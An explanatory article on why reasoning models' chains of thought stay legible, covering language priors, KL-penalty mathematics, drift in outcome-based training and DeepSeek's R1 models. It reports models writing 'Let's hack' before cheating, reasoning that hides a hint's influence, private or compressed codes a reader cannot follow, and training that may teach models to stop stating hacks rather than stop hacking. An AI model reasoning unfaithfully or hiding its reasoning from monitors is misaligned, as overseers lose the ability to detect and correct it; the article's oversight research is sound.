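# Why AI models' written reasoning stays readable: language priors, KL penalties and the need to think in text

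## What it means for a model's reasoning to stay readable

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. So far these steps have mostly been in ordinary English or another human language, and developers read them, usually with the help of a second model, to catch the reasoning model cheating at its task or misleading a user. But the training that produces reasoning models mostly rewards right answers, and a model can reach a right answer through text that nobody can read. Three things may explain why the text has stayed largely readable: language habits from early training, a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, and the need to write steps down when a problem is hard.

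### How a model comes to write in steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next in a vast amount of human writing. The model then gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, and *Glitter* (2026) uses this to find stock phrases in official documents. These learned probabilities are the language prior. They favour typical text, which is not always clear. For example, a model can easily predict the stock phrases of a legal notice, which most people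 find hard to understand.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) includes a school problem in which Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, Aaron has 5 more than half of Raymond's number, and Raymond has 40. The task is to find how many Siobhan has. A model could answer 23 immediately, or it could first write that half of 40 is 20, so Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25 and Siobhan has 25 − 2 = 23. The model computes each new token from the ones before it, so once it has written 25, the last step is a single subtraction.

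*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model writing out its reasoning to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board before each reset. Anything the person wants to keep has to go on the board. Similarly, only the text passes from one run of the model to the next (models do store some intermediate values to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text). The comparison also shows how readability might fail. The board only has to make sense to the person using it, so they could write in abbreviations or a private code.

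Developers turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model by adding reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a rule gives each attempt a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. When the score depends only on whether the final result is right, the training is outcome-based. (The "RLVR" in Sullivan and Koller's title, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training of this kind.) *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of training methods for AI agents, explains that outcome-based training is appealing because checking an answer takes few resources and the standard is clear, while judgments of single steps tend to be subjective and inconsistent.

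The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero almost exactly this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model received an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers. Nonsense between the markers would also have earned the format reward.

### Why a reward for right answers leaves the wording free

Write x for the question, z for the chain of thought and y for the right answer. The model's chance of answering correctly is then

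π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

where π stands for the model's probabilities. The sum runs over every chain of thought that the model might write. Each one counts by how likely the model is to write it, times how likely the right answer is to follow. Sullivan and Koller take this quantity, averaged over problems, as the expected reward, and nothing in it depends on what z looks like. If a paragraph of clear English and a paragraph of private shorthand lead to 23 equally often, the reward favours neither.

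Sullivan and Koller found a mild case in their own experiments. After outcome-based training, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, calculated that Aaron has 25 jewels and then wrote that Siobhan has "2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backwards, but the answer is right, so the model received full reward. In several of the Llama runs, the written reasoning still affected the answer. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from a different problem, the probability that the model gave to its original answer dropped by around 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

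Training can even reward text that contributes nothing to the answer, because the algorithm raises the probability of a successful attempt as a whole, including its useless parts. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of random-looking tokens in its model's reasoning, from which the model could recover. When the answer was still correct, the burst received the same reward as the sound reasoning around it, and the report concludes that such gibberish was likely to reinforce itself.

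Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome-based training sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions does set one. They caution that this result shows only what training permits and doesn't identify a cause of drift. Their measure of drift also grows without limit as the model's probability of producing some text that a person might have written approaches zero. A model that answered each question with a single fixed solution in clear English would therefore also count as infinitely far from human language. So the theorem does not predict gibberish, but it does establish that if the text stays readable, something other than the reward for correct answers keeps it readable.

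### Legible, faithful, monitorable

"Readable" can cover several different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most basic kind of readability is legibility, meaning that a human or another model can follow the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a language model to grade legibility from 0 to 4. Text gets a 4 if it is easy to follow throughout and in the same language as the question, and a 0 if it is gibberish or wholly in another language. Muddled or wrong reasoning can still get a 4, because the grader judges only whether a person could follow it. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the text includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. A complete solution in Chinese to a question in English could therefore get 0 for legibility and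 4 for coverage.

Some researchers use "legibility" to mean how useful a model's reasoning is to another model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weaker models could finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the best-performing models scored lowest. Because this test measures how much a text helps a weaker model, a terse text can score low even if it is perfectly clear to a person.

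A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer, and a fluent one can still be unfaithful. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a wrong answer endorsed by a professor. In 10,506 cases the model chose the hinted answer over the correct one, and in 11.8% of those cases neither its reasoning nor its answer acknowledged the hint. A person reading such a chain of thought might find an argument for option C but no mention of the professor. *Thought Branches* (2025) explains that comparing a model's answers with and without the hint can still reveal its influence, because adding the hint shifts the answers towards the hinted option even when the reasoning never mentions it.

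Conversely, a model may use text that a reader cannot follow, which is easiest to see when the model mixes languages. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its responses to mathematics problems written in Chinese. A reader who knew only one of the languages would lose track of the reasoning. When the researchers blocked English words, forcing the model to reason only in Chinese, its accuracy on the MATH500 problem set fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, so mixing affected the result in both cases but did not always help.

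Levy and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that computes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds ten to every number it writes down and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. An observer can read every number but will be wrong about all of them, even though the system still computes the series correctly.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, came closer to a demonstration. They prompted models to compress documents into symbols, emoji and scraps of several languages. The compressed text's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 14 to 22 times that of the originals. University students answered questions less accurately from the compressed version, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its accuracy. The comparison with people used only ten passages, and the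 compressed text was given to the model as input, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead a model to reason this way. It does suggest that models could use such text if they came to write it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict chosen properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor may find what a weaker one misses in the same text.

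Legible reasoning is not always enough for oversight. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts were exactly right on 42% of 59 test cases, while always guessing the most common verdict would have scored 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted the model's claim that a certain character in the input would make a program overflow its memory, which a human expert rejected as technically wrong. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly picked out the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. But a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success did not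 show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that it helped the monitor.

### Why developers read these texts, and what training does to them

Despite these gaps, the written reasoning has been useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they were about to do so. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, a monitor given the chain of thought did substantially better than one given only actions and final outputs. A stated plan may reveal the purpose of an action that looks innocent by itself.

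When developers find something objectionable in a chain of thought, an obvious next step is to train it away. Training that scores the chain of thought itself puts direct pressure on it. DeepSeek did this to improve readability. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language when training its successor, R1, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Penalizing every token of reasoning also applies direct pressure, though the penalty doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Scoring the content is the most worrying case, because a penalty for writing "Let's hack" may teach a model to stop hacking, or only to stop writing the phrase.

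Indirect pressure on the chain of thought comes from a reward or penalty aimed at something else. For example, developers might train a model's final answers to look pleasant and harmless. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning can pick up the same style even though it was never scored. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which developers use a monitor to spot cheating, fix the flaw in the training task that allowed it, and train again. Over several rounds, this removes the kinds of cheating that the models wrote about and leaves the kinds that never appeared in the text.

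### The three forces

The language prior means that the model starts reinforcement learning already reasoning in ordinary human text, and it may never need to stop. The KL penalty penalizes the model during training when its output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, a frozen earlier version of itself. This discourages strange wording even when it leads to the right answer. Necessity means that the model cannot solve sufficiently hard tasks without writing intermediate steps, because it can do only limited computation per token.

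The language prior and the KL penalty affect how a model words its reasoning, while the need to think in text affects whether the model writes its reasoning down at all. Neither influence can replace the other, because a model that needs written steps might still write them in a code like the one with the added tens, and a model that writes ordinary English might write nothing informative about a problem it can solve without written steps.

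## Language drift and the KL penalty, 2017 to 2024

Several years before reasoning models existed, researchers trained small language models on task reward and found that the models' English got worse. One remedy was the KL penalty. The amount of protection it gives to readable text is simple to calculate and depends heavily on one number that the developer chooses.

### Drift in small models

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained models to negotiate over how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls between two players. Each player had a private list of what the items were worth, 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they could not agree. The researchers collected 5,808 human negotiations and trained a model to imitate them. Then they had the model negotiate with a copy of itself and used reinforcement learning to improve its score.

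When both copies learned at the same time, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues report this in one sentence, without measurements. To prevent it, they froze one copy, so the other always negotiated with a partner trained only on human dialogue. They also made one update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The resulting model beat the imitation model by 7.1 points to 4.2 on average, and its perplexity on messages written by people rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers note that even this small rise may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

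Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used a translation task to measure language drift. One model translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. The English was in much the same position as a chain of thought, since it carried information to the next step but was not itself rewarded. The researchers kept correct English translations out of training and used them afterwards to check the model's English. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38.

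For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the first model now wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", then repeated "table" several more times. It left out the word "man", but the second model still produced the German "mann". One trained model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences that should have contained "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words.

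Much of the drift looks like damage from the training process rather than a better code for the task. When Lee and colleagues froze the French-to-English model and trained only the English-to-German model, the German score still reached 22.37, so letting the English change added only about two points. Adding a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability raised the German score further, to about 27, and brought the English score back to between 21.63 and 25.05. This suggests that a constraint could prevent much of the drift without lowering the task score.

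The reward for probable English improved grammar more than meaning. In the sentence about the old man, the model now wrote fluently about a jacket but left out that it was black. It also added stray quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models. The researchers got the best results when they also rewarded English that matched a photograph of the scene. They found no swaps like "punk" for "child" in that version.

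Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tried a KL penalty on a similar problem. A speaker model described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener model had to pick the right one. Both learned from whether the listener succeeded. Most of the speakers started from a model trained on human captions. The researchers also tested each speaker with human listeners, and on the harder pairs of pictures they found:

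| Speaker | Listener model correct | Human listener correct | Log probability of messages as English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no task reward | 77% | 78% | −8.63 |
| Task reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.00 |
| Task reward, KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.75 |
| Task reward, never trained on English | 98% | 50% | not given |

The last column gives scores from a separate language model, and lower scores mean the message is further from ordinary English. The scores add up over words, so a long, repetitive message scores especially low. Without the penalty, one message began "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. With the penalty, the speaker described the same scene as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but wrong. People also understood the speaker trained with the penalty less well than the plain captioning model, which had no training on the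 task. Among the speakers that wrote their own captions, people best understood one with a frozen captioning model, at 86%. Training affected only which of 20 proposed captions that speaker chose.

In a further experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so it could not produce bad English. As the researchers let more of the two networks train together, the listener model's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while human accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener model still picked the right one. Training had given the sentence some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. Testing the caption for fluency or accuracy would not detect it, because the caption was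 fluent and true.

Korbak and colleagues, in their 2025 case for monitoring chains of thought, cite this work as early evidence that outcome rewards can move a model away from legible English. The comparison is limited because these models were tiny by current standards and had far weaker language priors than a modern model. Lee and colleagues' translators, for example, had one layer of 256 units and had learned their English from TED talks. But a reasoning model is more exposed to drift in one respect, because it writes and reads its chain of thought with the same weights, so the writer and the reader always learn together. They also learned together when Lewis and colleagues' negotiators diverged from human language and when Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker acquired its private meanings.

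### How the penalty came into language-model training

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues had already used a KL penalty on networks that generated melodies and molecules. To teach a network rules of music theory without it forgetting what it had learned from real melodies, they kept a frozen copy of the original network as the reference model. They compared this with a simpler method, which only rewards notes to which the frozen copy gives high probability. The simpler method's flaw is that its ideal solution is to produce the single best-scoring sequence every time, whereas a KL penalty also rewards variety and so favors a spread of outputs. Lee and colleagues later used the simpler kind of reward for their model's English, along with a separate bonus for variety, and the model still overused common words.

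Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. People read four continuations of a text and picked the best. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In some tasks, the researchers asked people only about style, such as which continuation was the most cheerful, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty was also meant to keep GPT-2 writing text that the reward model could judge reliably.

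They also tried training without the KL penalty, using a classifier that rewarded positive sentiment. For three different story openings, the model wrote the same continuation: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" On average, the classifier rated the model's output 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety only made the gibberish more varied.

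A coding error demonstrated the penalty's effect. It reversed the reward overnight, so the model learned to write whatever people rated lowest. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The output was still readable because the penalty kept the model close to natural language.

### The objective and its optimum

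Let t be a complete text that a model might write in reply to a question, including both reasoning and answer. Write r(t) for its reward, π(t) for the probability that the model in training gives it, and π_ref(t) for the probability that the reference model gives it. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(t)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π means the average over texts that the model writes, and the KL divergence is

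KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t π(t) · log(π(t) / π_ref(t))

The divergence is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, which sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence from the reference model.

Without a KL penalty, the model that best meets the training objective puts all its probability on whichever texts have the highest reward. If there is only one such text, the model writes it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and list studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which reward training made text less fluent or more repetitive. A perfect reward function would not solve the problem, because writing only the highest-reward texts would still maximize the objective.

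With the penalty, the optimum is different. Ziegler and colleagues had already stated the formula for it, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley derived it for β = 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for any β, which works by rewriting the objective as a distance from the optimum. Since both terms of J are averages over the model's own texts, they can be combined:

J(π) = E_π[r(t) − β · log(π(t) / π_ref(t))]

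The reward r(t) equals β · log exp(r(t)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E_π[log(π(t) / (π_ref(t) · exp(r(t)/β)))]

The expression that π(t) is now divided by, π_ref(t) · exp(r(t)/β), would be a set of probabilities if it added up to 1 over all texts. To make it do so, divide it by its sum, Z, and call the result π*:

π*(t) = π_ref(t) · exp(r(t)/β) / Z

Putting this back into the objective gives

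J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is a constant, because Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. So under the best possible model, each text's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r(t)/β) and rescaled.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. The reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. When β is small, the reward counts as almost conclusive evidence, and when β is large, it changes the prior only modestly. The KL penalty therefore makes the language prior part of the objective throughout training, provided that the reference model writes ordinary language. Without the penalty, the language prior determines only where training starts.

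### What this means for readable text

Take an unreadable text u and a clear text c. In the ratio of their probabilities, Z cancels:

π*(u) / π*(c) = (π_ref(u) / π_ref(c)) · exp((r(u) − r(c)) / β)

If both texts reach the right answer and get the same reward, the exponential equals 1, and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. The reward alone doesn't favour either text, so any penalty above zero favours whichever one the reference model was more likely to write.

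As an invented example, suppose the reference model writes a clear, correct solution to a problem 20% of the time, an unreadable but correct one 0.01% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.1, so exp(1/β) is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The optimal model then writes clear, correct solutions 99.93% of the time, unreadable but correct ones 0.05% of the time, and wrong ones 0.02% of the time. Both kinds of correct solution become about five times as common, so clear ones still outnumber unreadable ones 2,000 to 1.

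The odds change when the rewards differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference can be at most 1, so the odds of unreadable against clear text can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that limit is again about 22,000. If the unreadable text started at one in a billion relative to the clear one, it can reach at most about 1 in 45,000. If it started at 1 in 10,000, it could end up more than twice as common as the clear text. At β = 0.001, the limit is e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits, which is no limit in practice. (Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, but their rewards had no fixed range, so this limit doesn't apply directly to their models.)

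With a reward just for right answers, the full factor applies only if clear reasoning always fails. Suppose instead that the reference model answers correctly 90% of the time after a piece of shorthand and 60% of the time after a clear explanation. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the shorthand over the clear explanation by only about 1.5, whether β is 0.1 or 0.001, because the model can also earn the reward by finishing its clear explanations correctly more often.

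Small rewards for something other than correctness are more dangerous. Suppose a bonus for brevity adds 0.05 to the reward for the shorthand. At β = 0.1, the odds of the shorthand grow by a factor of about 1.6. At β = 0.001, they grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros. At the lower β, a bonus that looks negligible beside the reward for a right answer could therefore determine how the model writes.

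This describes the optimum, but training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task and found their model significantly below it after two million training samples, although longer training closed most of the gap. Chance matters more before the optimum, because the penalty may be too weak to remove odd wording that training happened to reinforce. If a text becomes 1,000 times as probable as in the reference model, the penalty for writing it is β · log 1,000, which is 0.69 at β = 0.1, a large part of the reward for a right answer, but only 0.007 at β = 0.001. With such a small β, bursts of gibberish like those in ZAYA1-8B's reasoning could persist for a long time, even if the optimal model would produce hardly any.

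Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that the theory offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also acknowledge that it does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Long texts and the per-token penalty

The penalty on a text is a sum over its tokens:

log(π(t) / π_ref(t)) = Σ_k log(π(t_k | t_<k) / π_ref(t_k | t_<k))

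where t_k is the token at position k and t_<k is everything before it. Small changes at each token therefore add up in a long chain of thought. The optimal model never pays more in penalty than it gains in reward, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total divergence is at most 1/β. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment model a divergence of 10 over continuations of just 24 tokens. Spread over a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the same 10 would allow an average change of only 0.001 per token.

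This is less strict than it sounds because the model does not have to spread the divergence evenly across tokens. It could use most of it on a few tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model. The reference model also predicts each token from the text so far, including the odd parts. Once a model has written a sentence in Chinese, the reference model will assign a higher probability to more Chinese, so most of the penalty comes from the switch and little from what follows. The penalty for a private shorthand might fall in the same way if its pattern were easy to continue.

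Developers can also weaken the penalty by averaging it over tokens instead of adding it up. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the same β then has one ten-thousandth of the effect. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting the penalty at each token by how certain the reference model was, so that the trained model can explore more where the reference model was less certain. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems, which contain little wording that could drift. In prose, the reference model may often be uncertain simply because there are many good ways to continue a sentence, and a weaker penalty there could allow more odd wording.

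### Close to which model?

The reference model can differ from the original pretrained model. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books and adjusted its probabilities to favour likely words more strongly. The penalty then kept the model close to typical book prose. Similarly, if a developer trains a reasoning model to imitate clear worked solutions and uses the result as the reference, the penalty favours that style. If the reference already mixed languages, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, the penalty would help preserve the mixing.

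The reference can also change during training. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier method, Ψ-learning, that measured each new version of a model against the version just before it. This keeps every step small but sets no fixed limit on the total distance. Suppose that a developer trains a model to the optimum, makes it the new reference and repeats the process with the same reward. Each round multiplies a text's probability by exp(r(t)/β) again, so after n rounds

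π_n(t) ∝ π_ref(t) · exp(n · r(t) / β)

where π_ref is still the original reference. The result is the same as a single round with β divided by n. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 raise the limit on the odds from about 22,000 to e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. Texts with equal rewards would still keep their original odds if every round reached its optimum exactly. In practice, odd wording that survives one round becomes part of the standard for the next.

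The explicit KL penalty may also deserve less credit than it gets. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using it often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, also limits how much the model changes at each step. A model trained without a KL penalty might therefore still write clearly because its training was short or its updates were small. This protection would weaken with longer training. None of the experiments up to 2020 described here involved a chain of thought, though researchers later tested the penalty on reasoning models.

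Staying close to a reference model doesn't make reasoning faithful either. The formula for the odds applies to any two texts, including one that states what determined the answer and one that omits it. If the reference model tends to follow a professor's hint without mentioning the professor, and both versions earn the same reward, the penalty preserves that tendency. The penalty also depends only on the probabilities of texts, not on what the model uses them for. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, "Mike has a hat" was a human-written caption, so a reference model trained on such captions probably wouldn't have given it an unusually low probability.

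## Models rewarded for correct answers, and what happened to their wording, 2025 to spring 2026

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL penalty so weak that it could hardly have constrained the model's wording. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, but it remained in human language. The language prior alone may explain why, because reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model writes.

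### How ordinary language can persist without a penalty

A model that starts out writing ordinary English will try many English solutions before it tries one in a private code, and it learns nothing about codes it never tries. If odd wording turns up and leads to the right answer as often as plain wording, the reward doesn't push the model to switch.

An idealized version of the training makes this exact. Suppose a developer samples an enormous number of texts from a model π₀, throws away the ones with wrong answers, and trains the model to reproduce the rest in the same proportions. If S is the share of texts that were correct, the new model is

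π₁(t) = π₀(t) / S for correct texts, and 0 for the others

This training makes every correct text more common by the same factor. In the earlier invented example, clear, correct solutions would rise from 20% to 99.95% of the model's output and unreadable, correct ones from 0.01% to 0.05%, so the ratio between them would stay at 2,000 to 1.

This new model is also the nearest one that always answers correctly. For any model q that writes only correct texts,

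KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₁) + log(1/S)

The last term is the same for every q, so the distance from the starting model is smallest when q = π₁. The best model under a KL penalty also approaches π₁ as β shrinks towards zero.

However, the training objective does not require models to keep using ordinary language. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective without a KL term depends only on the expected reward, not on the starting model. The path that training takes from the starting model favours ordinary language, so anything that changes that path can weaken the effect.

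Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how much models change when they learn from their own samples. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, rewarding only success and using no KL penalty. They trained other copies to imitate fixed answers to the same questions. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated tasks almost unchanged, while imitation reached the same level on the new task only by losing older skills. In a further comparison of algorithms, models that trained on their own outputs changed less whether or not they also learned from failed attempts, which suggests that the sampling is the cause.

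In a simple image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate solution nearest to the original model. A model trained to imitate that solution forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not minimize forgetting. They measured lost skills and changes in probability, not readability. They also note that reinforcement learning on large language models takes too much computation to run easily to convergence, so longer training might move a model further.

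The result from Shenfeld and colleagues doesn't contradict Sullivan and Koller's theorem that only imitation limits drift, because they measured how far models drifted, while the theorem concerns how far training allows them to drift. Imitation can also cause a lot of drift if the fixed answers a model learns from differ greatly from its usual style.

### What can still move the wording

Real training uses few samples, and chance can favour an odd word that contributes nothing. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question. It then gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that text:

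A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

When right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of the group that is right. That is about 0.26 if 15 of the 16 answers are right and about 3.9 if only one is. The advantage applies to the whole text, so an odd word in the only correct answer to a hard question is reinforced about 15 times as strongly as it would be in one of 15 correct answers to an easy question.

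Over enough samples, a useless word would also appear in failed attempts, and the pushes for and against it would roughly cancel. With only 16 samples, they may not. Once the word has become more common, it appears in more of the later successes and can be reinforced again. Researchers at Meta reportedly saw something like this while training a model on programming tasks. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it declined at first, but it could increase later, after some successful attempts happened to contain it.

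The language prior also offers less protection on tasks that the starting model can rarely do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tracked reinforcement learning in small puzzle-solving models. On easy puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already made. On hard puzzles, it more often brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, and more often strengthened wrong moves too.

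Sullivan and Koller propose that the same thing happens to language, with odd wording as a side effect of the search for new behaviour. They report more drift under outcome-based training than under imitation when the starting model lacked the ability the task required. Separate training runs from the same model on the same data also developed different wording. Chance explains these differences more easily than a single best language for reasoning, since the runs should have converged on such a language. However, several languages could be equally good.

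Length penalties work differently, because they favor some successful texts over others. Even a small one can matter a great deal when the KL penalty is weak, as the earlier example of a brevity bonus showed. The KL penalty can also act as a length penalty. Proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, reduces the reward at every token according to how far the model has diverged. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's work, says in its supplement that this may discourage long answers. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the training objective.

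Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often a program picks unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, it uses the model's own probabilities, and at lower temperatures it picks the most likely tokens more often.

Small differences in token probabilities add up over a long text. Suppose that at every position a model chooses between one sensible token and one nonsensical token, and gives the nonsensical one a probability of 1 in 10,000. At a temperature of 1, a 10,000-token chain of thought has a 63% chance of containing at least one nonsensical token. At 0.7, the chance is about 2%. A higher temperature during training gives the model more texts containing nonsense to learn from. A higher temperature in use can also make a model look less coherent than its probabilities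 suggest.

### DeepSeek's two models

Training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also changed the model's style, making some ordinary English words much more common. DeepSeek's researchers counted words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 steps.

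The KL penalty can explain little of that. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company set β to 0.001, which by the earlier calculations puts practically no limit on how far the odds can move. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the model trained against 26 references in turn. The later references already had whatever habits R1-Zero had acquired. The researchers explain that a model can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to balance exploration against stable training.

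GRPO also limits how much the model can gain by changing a text's probability within one round of updates. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage this limit was loose and applied only once a successful text had become 11 times as probable. DeepSeek found that a tighter limit hurt performance because it kept the model from learning from many tokens.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. This may not be a departure from the language prior. The pretraining data was mostly in those two languages, which DeepSeek's researchers suggest might be the cause. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that mixing counts as true drift, because bilingual people switch languages too.

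For R1, DeepSeek first trained a base model to imitate several thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an added language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Another round of imitation and a second stage of reinforcement learning followed. In that second stage, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text.

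To measure how much the language reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model gradually mixed languages more without the reward, while its language consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance comparable and made coding performance slightly worse. In this test, the language prior alone did not keep the model to one language, but adding a modest reward did. However, the reward measures only which language the words belong to, so a string of unrelated English words would get the maximum score.

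Sullivan and Koller say the lower performance is consistent with another of their theorems, which states that any cap on language drift also lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem does not prove that readable reasoning must be less accurate, because their measure of drift, as noted earlier, can be infinite even for clear English. The measure also covers answers, and people sometimes answer wrongly, so a model can drift simply by making fewer mistakes.

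Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model words its reasoning exactly as they do but is wrong only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 1.06. If it is wrong only once in a trillion attempts, its drift is about 2.44, although its wording is the same.

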